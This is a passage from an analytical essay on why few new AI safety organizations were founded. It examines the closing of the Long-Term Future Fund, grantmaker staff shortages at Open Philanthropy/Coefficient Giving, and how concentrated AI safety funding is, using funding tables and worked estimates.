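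The fund also gave stipends like Hobbhahn's to hundreds of people, most of whom did not start organizations. Its managers wrote in the appeal that each grant they highlighted, including the $316,000 for MATS, had a fairly high chance of being funded elsewhere. Hobbhahn might well have founded Apollo without the stipend.

If the fund had supported the people it turned away in autumn 2023, and they had moved at Hobbhahn's pace, they would have started organizations in 2025. Doubling the fund's budget would therefore have done little to increase the number founded in 2023.

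### Where the fund stands in 2026

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by Parikh and dated August 11, 2026, announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Parikh said that other funders now made many grants of a kind that few had made when the fund began, and that its managers had found work they considered more valuable. Many of the grants Parikh liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Parikh did not give a lack of money as a reason.

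The fund had about $3.7 million left. About $2.8 million of that is for existing applications and other projects within its scope, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, compared with Lightspeed's $9.62 million in 2023. Its funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can, which helps ordinary donors choose where to give, had relied on these two funds for grants in this area since 2023.

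The remaining $0.9 million or so is going to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor that EA Funds set up with a full-time head. The new fund plans to keep most grants below $150,000 and accept applications from anyone at any time. EA Funds expects far more money to reach AI safety soon and thinks there are too few organizations to spend it. The new fund is starting with about as much money as the old one had in July 2023, and EA Funds believes the new fund could spend several times more.

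## The view that funders have too few staff to assess new organizations

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, and she had no team. She would probably have handled any proposal from a founder who wanted to do technical research and needed more money than the Long-Term Future Fund could give. In a public comment responding to the many people who said that AI safety had run short of money, Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it, including on some new organizations. But she warned that founders would not necessarily find it easy to get a grant, because Open Philanthropy did not have the staff to assess all the plausible proposals.

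Cotra started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics. After that, renewals and referrals from Open Philanthropy's existing advisers took up much of her time, and she tried to keep the rest for strategy and hiring. She put off open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. A founder whom none of the advisers knew therefore had no obvious way to apply.

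Open Philanthropy was also more willing to pay for someone's PhD or career change than to fund the same person to start an organization. In its experience, seed funding often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Cotra was very uncertain how to think about these grants, and the senior staff had not had time to settle on a policy.

### Why seed grants lose out

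A grantmaker who is short of time will probably handle renewals first. Renewals take less work, and an existing grantee's staff may lose their jobs if the answer comes late, while little happens if a new organization's proposal waits another month. A written policy on seed grants would help, because the grantmaker could check each proposal against it. Without one, as Cotra pointed out, the grantmaker has to work out afresh whether and how to make each seed grant, so a busy grantmaker is more reluctant to begin.

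If grantmakers handle renewals first, a small change in workload can have a large effect on new organizations. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year, renewals take 1,200 of them, and investigating a new organization takes 40. The remaining 400 hours are enough for ten investigations. If existing grantees grow and their renewals take 1,500 hours, there is time for only two. If a second grantmaker joins instead, there is time for 50.

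Open Philanthropy did fund new organizations in this period, though its shortage of staff limited how many such grants it could assess. It made a seed grant to Apollo Research in June 2023, when Cotra was still working alone.

### How the team shrank to one person

Open Philanthropy once had more people doing this work. According to Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023), Daniel Dewey ran the program at first, and by about 2020 it had three people, plus half of Asya Bergal's time. All three left for other roles in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then handled the bigger grants and Bergal handled the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work.

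In *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a public question session about jobs at Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser explained why he had also been slow to hire for the governance team. His strategy kept changing, and he did not want to hire people into roles that might soon disappear. He now thought waiting had been a mistake and wished he had started hiring by 2021 at the latest. Even after three recent hires, he said, his team was constantly turning down opportunities because it had no time for them.

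But spending had not fallen along with the number of staff. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022 and a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Both figures were considerably higher than in the previous several years, when more people worked on the program. She thought the total could easily double with more staff, but by her own figures it had also grown with fewer. A funder that is short of staff can maintain its spending by making larger grants to groups it already knows, so we can learn little from the total about whether anyone has time to assess new founders.

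### Was Open Philanthropy trying hard to hire?

Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted in 2023 that staff time was Open Philanthropy's real constraint. Zhang agreed that it was one of the two most likely explanations, along with a lack of strategic vision, but was not sure that Open Philanthropy was trying very hard to hire. Zhang also noted that people who could presumably do the job well, such as Karnofsky, had moved to other projects. Open Philanthropy might also have been saving its money until it had a better idea of what to fund.

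Pay is one sign of how much a funder wants grantmakers. During the question session, Zhang compared Open Philanthropy's salaries with those for similar jobs and found that most of those jobs had higher maximum pay. Technical safety researchers at nonprofits could earn up to about $400,000, and the police force of the Bay Area's rail system paid up to $203,000. Zhang disclosed having applied to work at Open Philanthropy.

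Philip Zealley, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy, replied that it aimed to pay at the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations. He conceded that technical researchers at nonprofits were a fair comparison, and said that Open Philanthropy had moderately raised pay for its technical roles and was planning a separate scale for them. This suggests that it had previously based pay on what other foundations offered, even though it was competing with research groups for the same people.

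Open Philanthropy seems to have been serious about hiring by autumn 2023, but it had started late. Cotra began recruiting privately early that year but had gained only one new colleague by October. That autumn, Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 positions across its teams working on catastrophic risks. Partway through the round, the technical safety roles had attracted 53 applicants, about half as many as the governance roles. In its review of 2024, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety, partly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior people.

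### What an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth

By late 2025, the technical team had three people investigating grants, according to Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Mendel, who had joined a year earlier, expected the team to make over $140 million in grants that year. That is about $47 million in grants per investigator, or about $29,000 per hour of work if each worked 1,600 hours.

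Suppose a founder asks for a $300,000 seed grant and assessing the request takes 40 hours. That is $7,500 in funding for each hour of the grantmaker's time. If the funder has more money than its staff can assess, this grant has to do about four times as much good per dollar as the average grant to be as good a use of staff time.

All the hours in this table are assumptions, since Coefficient Giving does not publish how long its investigations take:

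| Grant | Amount | Hours | Dollars per hour | Good per dollar needed, compared with the average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average technical grantmaking, 2025 | $47 million a year | 1,600 | $29,000 | 1 |
| Small seed grant | $300,000 | 40 | $7,500 | 3.9 |
| Small seed grant with a lighter check | $300,000 | 10 | $30,000 | 1.0 |
| Seed grant the size of Apollo's | $1.5 million | 40 | $38,000 | 0.8 |
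| The same grant with a longer investigation | $1.5 million | 80 | $19,000 | 1.5 |
| Large renewal | $70 million | 200 | $350,000 | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, a seed grant as large as Apollo's competes fairly well for a grantmaker's time, even if it takes twice as long to assess. Founders lose out if they want a few hundred thousand dollars to try something, which is what most new founders can sensibly ask for. Renewing a large grantee's funding takes so little time per dollar that a grantmaker should nearly always do it first.

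The factor of four is probably too high, because it treats unspent money as worthless when the funder could still spend it later. Suppose money saved for later does 1 unit of good per dollar, and the average grant does 1.5. An hour spent on average grants then gains about 14,600 units (half a unit per dollar on $29,000). To gain as much from $7,500, the seed grant has to do about 2.9 units of good per dollar, about twice as much as the average grant.

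Measuring grantmaking in dollars per hour also leaves out what a small grant can lead to. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said that its first grant to the program that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project of some people at Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows. A grantmaker trying only to move as much money as possible that year would have skipped the grant.

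### What happened when the team tripled

The best evidence that staff time limited grantmaking comes from 2024 and 2025. The technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. Mendel wrote that the team thought the spread of impact per dollar across its grants had stayed about the same, and that it had roughly tripled its spending on the best grants as well as on the marginal ones.

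There were probably a lot of good projects in 2024 that nobody at Coefficient Giving had time to find or assess. A shortage of good projects would have forced the new staff to fund worse ones, and a shortage of money would have left them little extra to give away, but neither seems to have happened.

However, the grantmakers were judging the impact of their own grants, in a post meant to recruit more grantmakers. Many of the 2025 grants were only months old, so nobody could yet know how well they would turn out. Money and staff also grew together. A foundation that has decided to spend more will hire people to help it do so, and hiring them without raising the budget might have barely increased spending. Mendel also did not say how much of the growth went to new organizations, and his examples include enlarging Redwood Research and Apollo as well as starting new projects.

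Mendel describes one case in which a grantmaker's time helped produce an organization. Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. A grantmaker in a hurry could have approved or rejected that request in a few minutes. After several conversations, Mendel instead gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They started a company, Theorem, which the startup program Y Combinator accepted. The founders say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

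A colleague thought an extra grantmaker could also matter so much because of their expertise. Mendel knew about interpretability and alignment theory, and without him the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in those fields. The colleague thought there were probably other fields of similar size that nobody on the team knew well enough to fund. If so, a founder in one of them could face a long delay even when the team was not especially busy.

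### Proposals that waited

Julian Hazell left Coefficient Giving's governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years. He later wrote that he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar be rejected or wait longer than they should have, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He said ideas for new projects also came up regularly, but the team never had time to explore them seriously.

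Hazell saw these proposals himself, which makes his account more useful than a general complaint about being busy. But he did not say how many there were or how many came from new organizations. He was also trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and was about to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. "Plausibly" above the bar is a judgment made before investigation, so some of the proposals would presumably have failed a closer look.

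He estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. He spent 20 minutes on the 30 to 60 estimate and had low confidence in it. He also checked old staff lists and found that Coefficient Giving's program staff on catastrophic risks had grown to about 2 to 2.5 times their number between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while its technical safety grants had grown more than fivefold over roughly the same period.

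Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, thought the field already had plenty of grantmakers. He assumed about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the typical organization employs ten people, each grantmaker covers about three, and renewals for well-known groups should not take long. A grantmaker from Coefficient Giving answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch was not convinced, and said that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should leave and start projects.

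Abramovitch's ratio makes it hard to believe that renewals alone fill a grantmaker's year. But it includes only people who already have jobs in the field. The 1,400 leaves out people who would have worked at organizations that never started because nobody read their proposals, so a shortage of grantmakers would make the ratio look better.

### Three investigators or seventy staff

A reader could easily conclude that Coefficient Giving had three people working on AI safety grants, or 70. Both numbers are in circulation, and they count different people. The three are the grant investigators on the technical team in November 2025. The 70 comes from the July 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which covers all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work and adds a share of its support staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has since updated the count:

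| Who counts | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Grant investigators on the technical safety team | November 2025 | 3 |
| Staff working on grants who seem to focus on AI safety | July 2026 | about 30 |
| The same, plus a share of operations, communications and partnerships | July 2026 | 70 |
| Staff working on grants who belong to AI teams | November 2026 | 43 |
| The same, plus a share of operations, communications and partnerships | November 2026 | 75 |

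The larger counts include the governance and field-building teams, as well as managers and others who work on grants but may not investigate them. A technical founder in late 2025 therefore depended on three people, even though dozens of others at the same funder worked on AI. If Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, as Manifund expects, each of the 43 people will account for about $23 million.

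### The argument of May 2026

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser claimed that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually stay in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often ended its hiring rounds with fewer people than it had planned for.

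Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), found this view confusing. SFF gives people who know the field a month or two to look into applications, then directs millions of dollars on their advice. Alexander thought that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He also named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade Research, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He wondered why they still needed more money if funders already had it available to spend.

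Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organization might still have a gap in its budget:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't afford to recheck every grantee every few months.
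- It is waiting for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate soon.

More staff would help funders recheck grantees and clear the queue, but would not help an organization that does not meet the funder's standards, and would do little for one that wants other funders. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was, so his answer shows that gaps and unspent money can exist together, but not how much of the gap comes from a lack of staff.

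His better reply to Alexander was that most of the new employees' time on his team would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which takes far more time and knowledge than answering applications. A temporary recommender can tell fairly quickly that MATS or Apollo deserves more money, because they have years of work to look at. But giving each of the five another $10 million would use up $50 million and create no new organizations. Coefficient Giving could spend much of its most visible unspent money by giving existing grantees more, so that money is weak evidence that it is turning away founders.

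SFF is also slower than Alexander's description suggests. Its main 2026 round had 12 recommenders and recommended $63.13 million. If each recommender worked full-time for one to two months, they recommended $32 million to $63 million per person-year, about the same rate as Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025. Since the recommenders work part-time, their real rate is probably higher, but this estimate leaves out the staff who run the process. Applications closed on April 22 and the recommendations came out on September 30. According to Manifund, the head of the organization that runs the rounds admitted that its process had caused delays and that some applications the recommenders wanted to fund did not go ahead.

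### Too few grantmakers, or too high a bar?

One reader asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving did not hire the next-best candidate. He said it sometimes did, but would not hire anyone below its high bar, partly because managers have little time to spare. Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration when he got his offer. Muehlhauser expected the bar to come down slightly, but thought that lowering it a lot would do harm in the long run. He acknowledged that this might be the wrong choice.

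Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its 2026 hiring round because it did not have enough applications. An applicant later posted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. The round covered biosecurity as well as AI, and many of the applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, Coefficient Giving reported a shortage of grantmakers much as it reported a shortage of founders. In both cases, many people apply but few meet a standard that outsiders can't check.

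Experienced managers may be the hardest staff to find. Muehlhauser said that he had hired several people straight from university or graduate school who soon moved large sums, but that he could hire only so many before he needed more managers. Hazell agreed that senior people were harder to find, and thought that Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. The shortage of managers limits how quickly Coefficient Giving can use its money to add staff, because it can advertise 20 junior jobs in a month but needs years to develop the people who would supervise them.

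Another reader suggested that funders check proposals less thoroughly instead of hiring more staff. By June 2026, Hazell had the impression that funders were already doing this. Coefficient Giving has confirmed that it shortened its investigations, cut steps from its approval process and now requires only one person besides the investigator to actively approve a typical grant. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

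Coefficient Giving's spending therefore grew much faster than its number of grantmakers could have, so the time it took to make a grant was partly its own choice. But its grants also got larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The shorter process may also help new founders, but these grants mostly show that Coefficient Giving became faster at funding people it already knew.

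It still describes staff time as the main limit on its growth, but by mid-October its careers page had no open roles, only an option to send a general expression of interest. It may have been busy training the people it had just hired, but Zhang's doubt from 2023 is still reasonable.

### Ways to spend with less staff time

Prizes take little staff time per dollar because the funder pays only for results. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person vehicle to space twice within two weeks. It attracted 26 teams, which spent more than $100 million between them, and the prize's staff didn't have to choose the best team in advance.

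But those teams had to find the $100 million themselves. A founder who can't pay rent without a seed grant gains nothing from a prize paid after the work is done, unless an investor or another donor will lend against it. A prize also needs clear criteria for winning. A funder could probably define them for a router that blocks the theft of model weights, a project Muehlhauser wanted. Defining them for good policy advice would be much harder, and writing the rules also takes expert time. SFF is offering $5 million to $20 million for safety inspections between the leading AI companies, but the organizations best placed to win that money already exist.

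Standard terms look more promising for new organizations. Y Combinator accepts 250 to 300 startups at a time and gives each the same $500,000 deal. Unlike a charity, though, it owns a share of each company, so one great success can pay for hundreds of failures. Later investors also help to sort the good companies from the bad, while an AI safety funder would have to judge for itself which organizations deserved a second grant.

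Some funders have begun to offer something similar in AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field, offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new AI safety and biosecurity projects and organizations. The application takes about 45 minutes and the decision about four weeks. BlueDot also runs a five-day program for founders that can lead to a grant of up to $200,000. It has not published how many seed grants it has made, so it is too early to say how many organizations will result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project in one batch, but these fund research projects, not new organizations.

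Funders can also have people with other jobs assess grants part-time. One commenter had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who would make good grantmakers. Many did not want to leave research but were willing to give away money part-time. About 40 people already do this for SFF's Speculation Grants, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons has 15 part-time evaluators and now expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, well above its original estimate. Coefficient Giving also takes MATS fellows to investigate grants and help prepare new organizations, although the fellows need a mentor's time.

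The simplest remedy may be to spend less time assessing each small seed grant. Suppose a funder has 400 hours to assess seed grants of $300,000 each. If it spends 40 hours on each, it can make 10 grants at a total cost of $3 million, and if half of the organizations succeed, it gets five good ones. If it spends 10 hours on each, it can make 40 grants at a total cost of $12 million, and even if the success rate falls to 30 percent, it gets 12 good ones.

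These success rates are invented, and the quicker method also produces 28 failures instead of five. Some of those failures could do real damage, such as by speeding up dangerous research or making governments trust the field less. Small grants also require nearly as much legal and administrative work as large ones. The quicker method costs $1 million per good organization, compared with $600,000 for the slower one. Given the higher cost, the Long-Term Future Fund was right to be careful in 2023. Coefficient Giving has much less reason to be careful in 2026, and would have even less if the donations expected from Anthropic's founders and staff arrive.

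## The view that too few separate funders decide

A funder with plenty of money and staff can still turn down a good founder because its grantmaker misjudges the project or its main donor doesn't want to be associated with that kind of work. In a field with several funders of similar size, the founder can apply to another. In AI safety, one funder is so much larger than the others that its refusal may be final. The founder needs other funders to apply to, which a bigger budget or more grantmakers at the largest funder would not provide.

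### How the money divides

Manifund lists thirteen funders in the November 2026 edition of its bulletin. They include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also has several donors and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. The GTR AI Safety Fund gives away money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor.

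| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Open to applications from new founders, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | By email, but it answers few proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
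| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AISTOF | about 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72 percent** | **54 percent** | |

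Coefficient Giving's share falls even though its giving more than doubles. Economists often describe concentration by the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which they calculate by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. By that measure, the field had the equivalent of about 1.9 equal-sized funders in 2025 and has about 3.0 in 2026.

Several of these figures are guesses. In July, Manifund estimated Longview's giving at about $350 million by doubling its total for the first half of the year. By November it was using $200 million, from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. With the July figure, Coefficient Giving's share would be 50 percent. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1, the share would be 62 percent. The table also counts some money twice, since AISTOF makes some of its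 grants through Manifund and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture.

Donors can also leave the choice of grantees to others. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. SFF's recommenders assessed those applications, so a founder whom Coefficient Giving had turned down could still get Moskovitz's money. Coefficient Giving, in turn, advises dozens of other donors on AI safety, and they give some of their money on its advice.

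A new founder can apply to only some of the funders in the table. Among the funders other than Coefficient Giving, the six that take applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, a sixth of the group's total. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund mostly make grants well below $1 million. A founder who wants a seed grant the size of Apollo's can apply to Coefficient Giving, SFF, Lightcone Commons and perhaps GTR. Halcyon Futures, which Manifund left out of its table, also offers new nonprofits up to $3 million, but founders can reach it only by email.

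### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a founder has a 30 percent chance of a grant from each of five funders, who decide independently. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the founder has an 83 percent chance of at least one grant. If all five follow one judgment, the chance is only 30 percent. If they follow one judgment on half of the founders and decide independently on the rest, it is about 57 percent.

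For 100 such founders, five independent funders would fund 83 new organizations, compared with 30 for a single funder. This would take nearly three times as much money. It would also take more staff time, because the funders would have to make about 277 assessments instead of 100, assuming founders apply to one funder at a time and stop at the first yes. If there is only enough money for 30 seed grants, splitting it among five funders still produces 30 organizations, though probably different ones. Concentration can therefore limit the number of organizations only when someone has money and time to spare for founders the main funder rejects.

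The calculation also assumes that funders disagree because founders are hard to judge. If 30 percent of founders are good and every competent grantmaker can tell which ones, five funders will agree without copying each other, and having five instead of one does not change which founders are approved.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, discusses a further problem in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026). When any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs only the most optimistic of them to say yes, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of backing a particular harmful project, the chances change as follows:

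| Independent funders | Chance of a grant for a founder with 30 percent at each | Chance of a grant for a harmful project with 5 percent at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 66 percent | 14 percent |
| 5 | 83 percent | 23 percent |

Going from one funder to five makes the good founder 2.8 times as likely to get a grant, and the harmful project 4.5 times as likely. Lewars accepts that this danger is serious, especially in AI safety, but thinks it is a reason to have a few large professional funders that compare their assessments. The table partly supports him, because adding a second funder improves the good founder's chances more than adding any later one. However, the more the funders compare their assessments, the closer they come to making a single shared judgment.

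AI safety funders are closely connected. The head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. The advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program includes Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2023, and the head of AISTOF. The Long-Term Future Fund used to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy's money.

One funder's refusal can also influence other funders. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, appealed to the public for money after its usual donors declined. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that it would have to close within 30 days. One funder had told the center that third parties did not consider it a valuable funding opportunity. A reader of the appeal then advised other donors to be careful unless, for example, they knew why the earlier funders had refused and disagreed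 with them. The center closed, partly because of its own hiring mistakes. The reader's advice was sensible, because a grantmaker who has looked into a group may know something bad about it. But if donors follow such advice, several may turn a group down because of one investigation.

### The categories Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of causes and, by default, not enter new ones. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities.

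Benjamin Todd, who had written about the "funding overhang" in earlier years, saw the effects as a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that the organizations it supported often got 80 percent of their funding from it. He listed these kinds of work that it had recently stopped funding:

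- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on questions beyond alignment, such as whether AI systems could be sentient
- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong and the research institute MIRI
- outreach to high school students

Todd also named work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for other reasons. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000, because it was large and short of staff.

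Todd guessed that organizations in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that the funding bar they faced in the SFF round was 1.5 to 3 times as high as the bar for other organizations. If doubling the bar halves the number of projects that clear it, a bar 1.5 times as high excludes a third of the projects that would otherwise get money, and a bar three times as high excludes two thirds. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but Todd thought this still left gaps.

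Todd made these estimates while involved in one funding round, and the categories are his own, not Good Ventures'. Most of the organizations he suggested to donors already existed, so the higher bar mainly shows that existing groups were short of money. New groups in the same categories would presumably have faced a bar at least as high, because they had no results yet.

Good Ventures put the scale of its exits much lower, at less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and said it did not leave any whole program. But that amount could still be hard for other funders to replace. If Good Ventures was giving $600 million a year, 5 percent would be $30 million, while SFF gave $41 million in all of 2024. Some of the exits were unrelated to AI, such as those from work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, so the loss to AI safety was smaller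 than the total. The percentages also count only money that Good Ventures had been giving to existing grantees, so they leave out organizations that had not yet been founded.

Other donors replaced some of the money. In a forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone at Rethink Priorities estimated that the organization had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy supported work on digital sentience and US policy advocacy.

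On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds and to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

### Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks the exits were only part of the change. In a podcast introduced in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he argued that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, a project had to be both good and *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

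If Habryka is right, the requirement would be particularly hard on new organizations. An established think tank can point to ten years of publications that caused no embarrassment, while a new one has only its plans and its founder's reputation. A grantmaker who cannot easily raise a doubtful case with the donor will tend to drop it. Hiring a second grantmaker would not change this, because the donor's attention would still be limited.

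Habryka had a stake in the matter because Good Ventures had stopped funding his organization, among others. The podcast's hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly objected to this description of his motives. Moskovitz had called "PR risk" too narrow a frame and listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as other things he was short of. He also felt responsible for his grantees' actions and could not get to know all of them. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to specific misinterpretations but had confirmed the broad outline.

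The two accounts portray Moskovitz differently, but a founder in one of the affected areas would have had the same trouble under either. Both also describe limits that come from having one main donor. Ten donors of that size would each answer for a tenth of the grantees, and they would probably worry about different things.

### Coefficient Giving's own call for more funders

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field depends on it too much. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asked other philanthropists to enter the field and acknowledged that it and Good Ventures had blind spots. It was also glad that AISTOF had been making independent technical safety grants while Coefficient Giving was slow to increase its own.

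It also explained why some groups need other funders even when Good Ventures is willing to pay. A group working on European policy benefits from having recognizably European funders, and a conservative group benefits from having conservative funders. Many of its best grantees want to get less than half of their money from any single source. Suppose a policy group needs $2 million a year and will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. If it can raise only $400,000 elsewhere, it can accept only $400,000 from Good Ventures and has to manage on $800,000, even though Good Ventures is willing to give more.

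Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If every funder could support every project, donors would move their money toward the best remaining opportunities and the gap would shrink. A gap this large suggests that some good projects depend on a small part of the field's money. However, Coefficient Giving is estimating the value of its own advice in a post meant to attract donors.

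Matching may also account for part of the gap. If Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and a policy group does 1.5, an outside donor's dollar to that group does 1.5 units directly. If it also lets Good Ventures move a dollar from its marginal grant to the group, that adds 0.5, for a total of 2. For a group that does 3 units per dollar, the total is 5. With full matching, groups only 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant would therefore produce a range of 2 to 5. Todd's range for the higher bar is the same, but this may be a coincidence, because Coefficient Giving did not say how many of its recommendations unlock money in this way.

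New donors who rely on Coefficient Giving's advice would add money but not much independent judgment. Muehlhauser has written that the other donors his team advises decline most of its recommendations, so they have views of their own, but they can choose only among the projects his team shows them. A founder his team has overlooked needs a funder that does its own searching. Muehlhauser has said he hopes for several funders as large as Good Ventures with different strategies.

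### Which organizations this can explain

Lewars's test for too much concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. In 2026, another funder could usually do this for a new organization's first year, since SFF's main round could pay for about 40 seed grants the size of Apollo's. Replacing the main funder is harder later. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research comes to about $35 million a year, and only four other funders in the table expect to give at least twice that much in total in 2026. Two of them are closed to unsolicited proposals, a third answers few, and the fourth, the OpenAI Foundation, has no way to apply for AI safety money, so in practice all four have to find the founder themselves. Concentration is thus more likely to discourage founders who plan something very large than those who plan something small.

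The concentration explanation fits ordinary technical research groups poorly. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Apollo also had several funders in its first year. Concentrated funding also does little to explain the gaps on Muehlhauser's list, because the largest funder is actively looking for people to fill them.

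This explanation works much better for think tanks outside the United States, where American money can itself be a drawback. In the areas Good Ventures left, it fits the period from 2024 to late 2025, but the exits came too late to explain why so few organizations started in 2022 and 2023.

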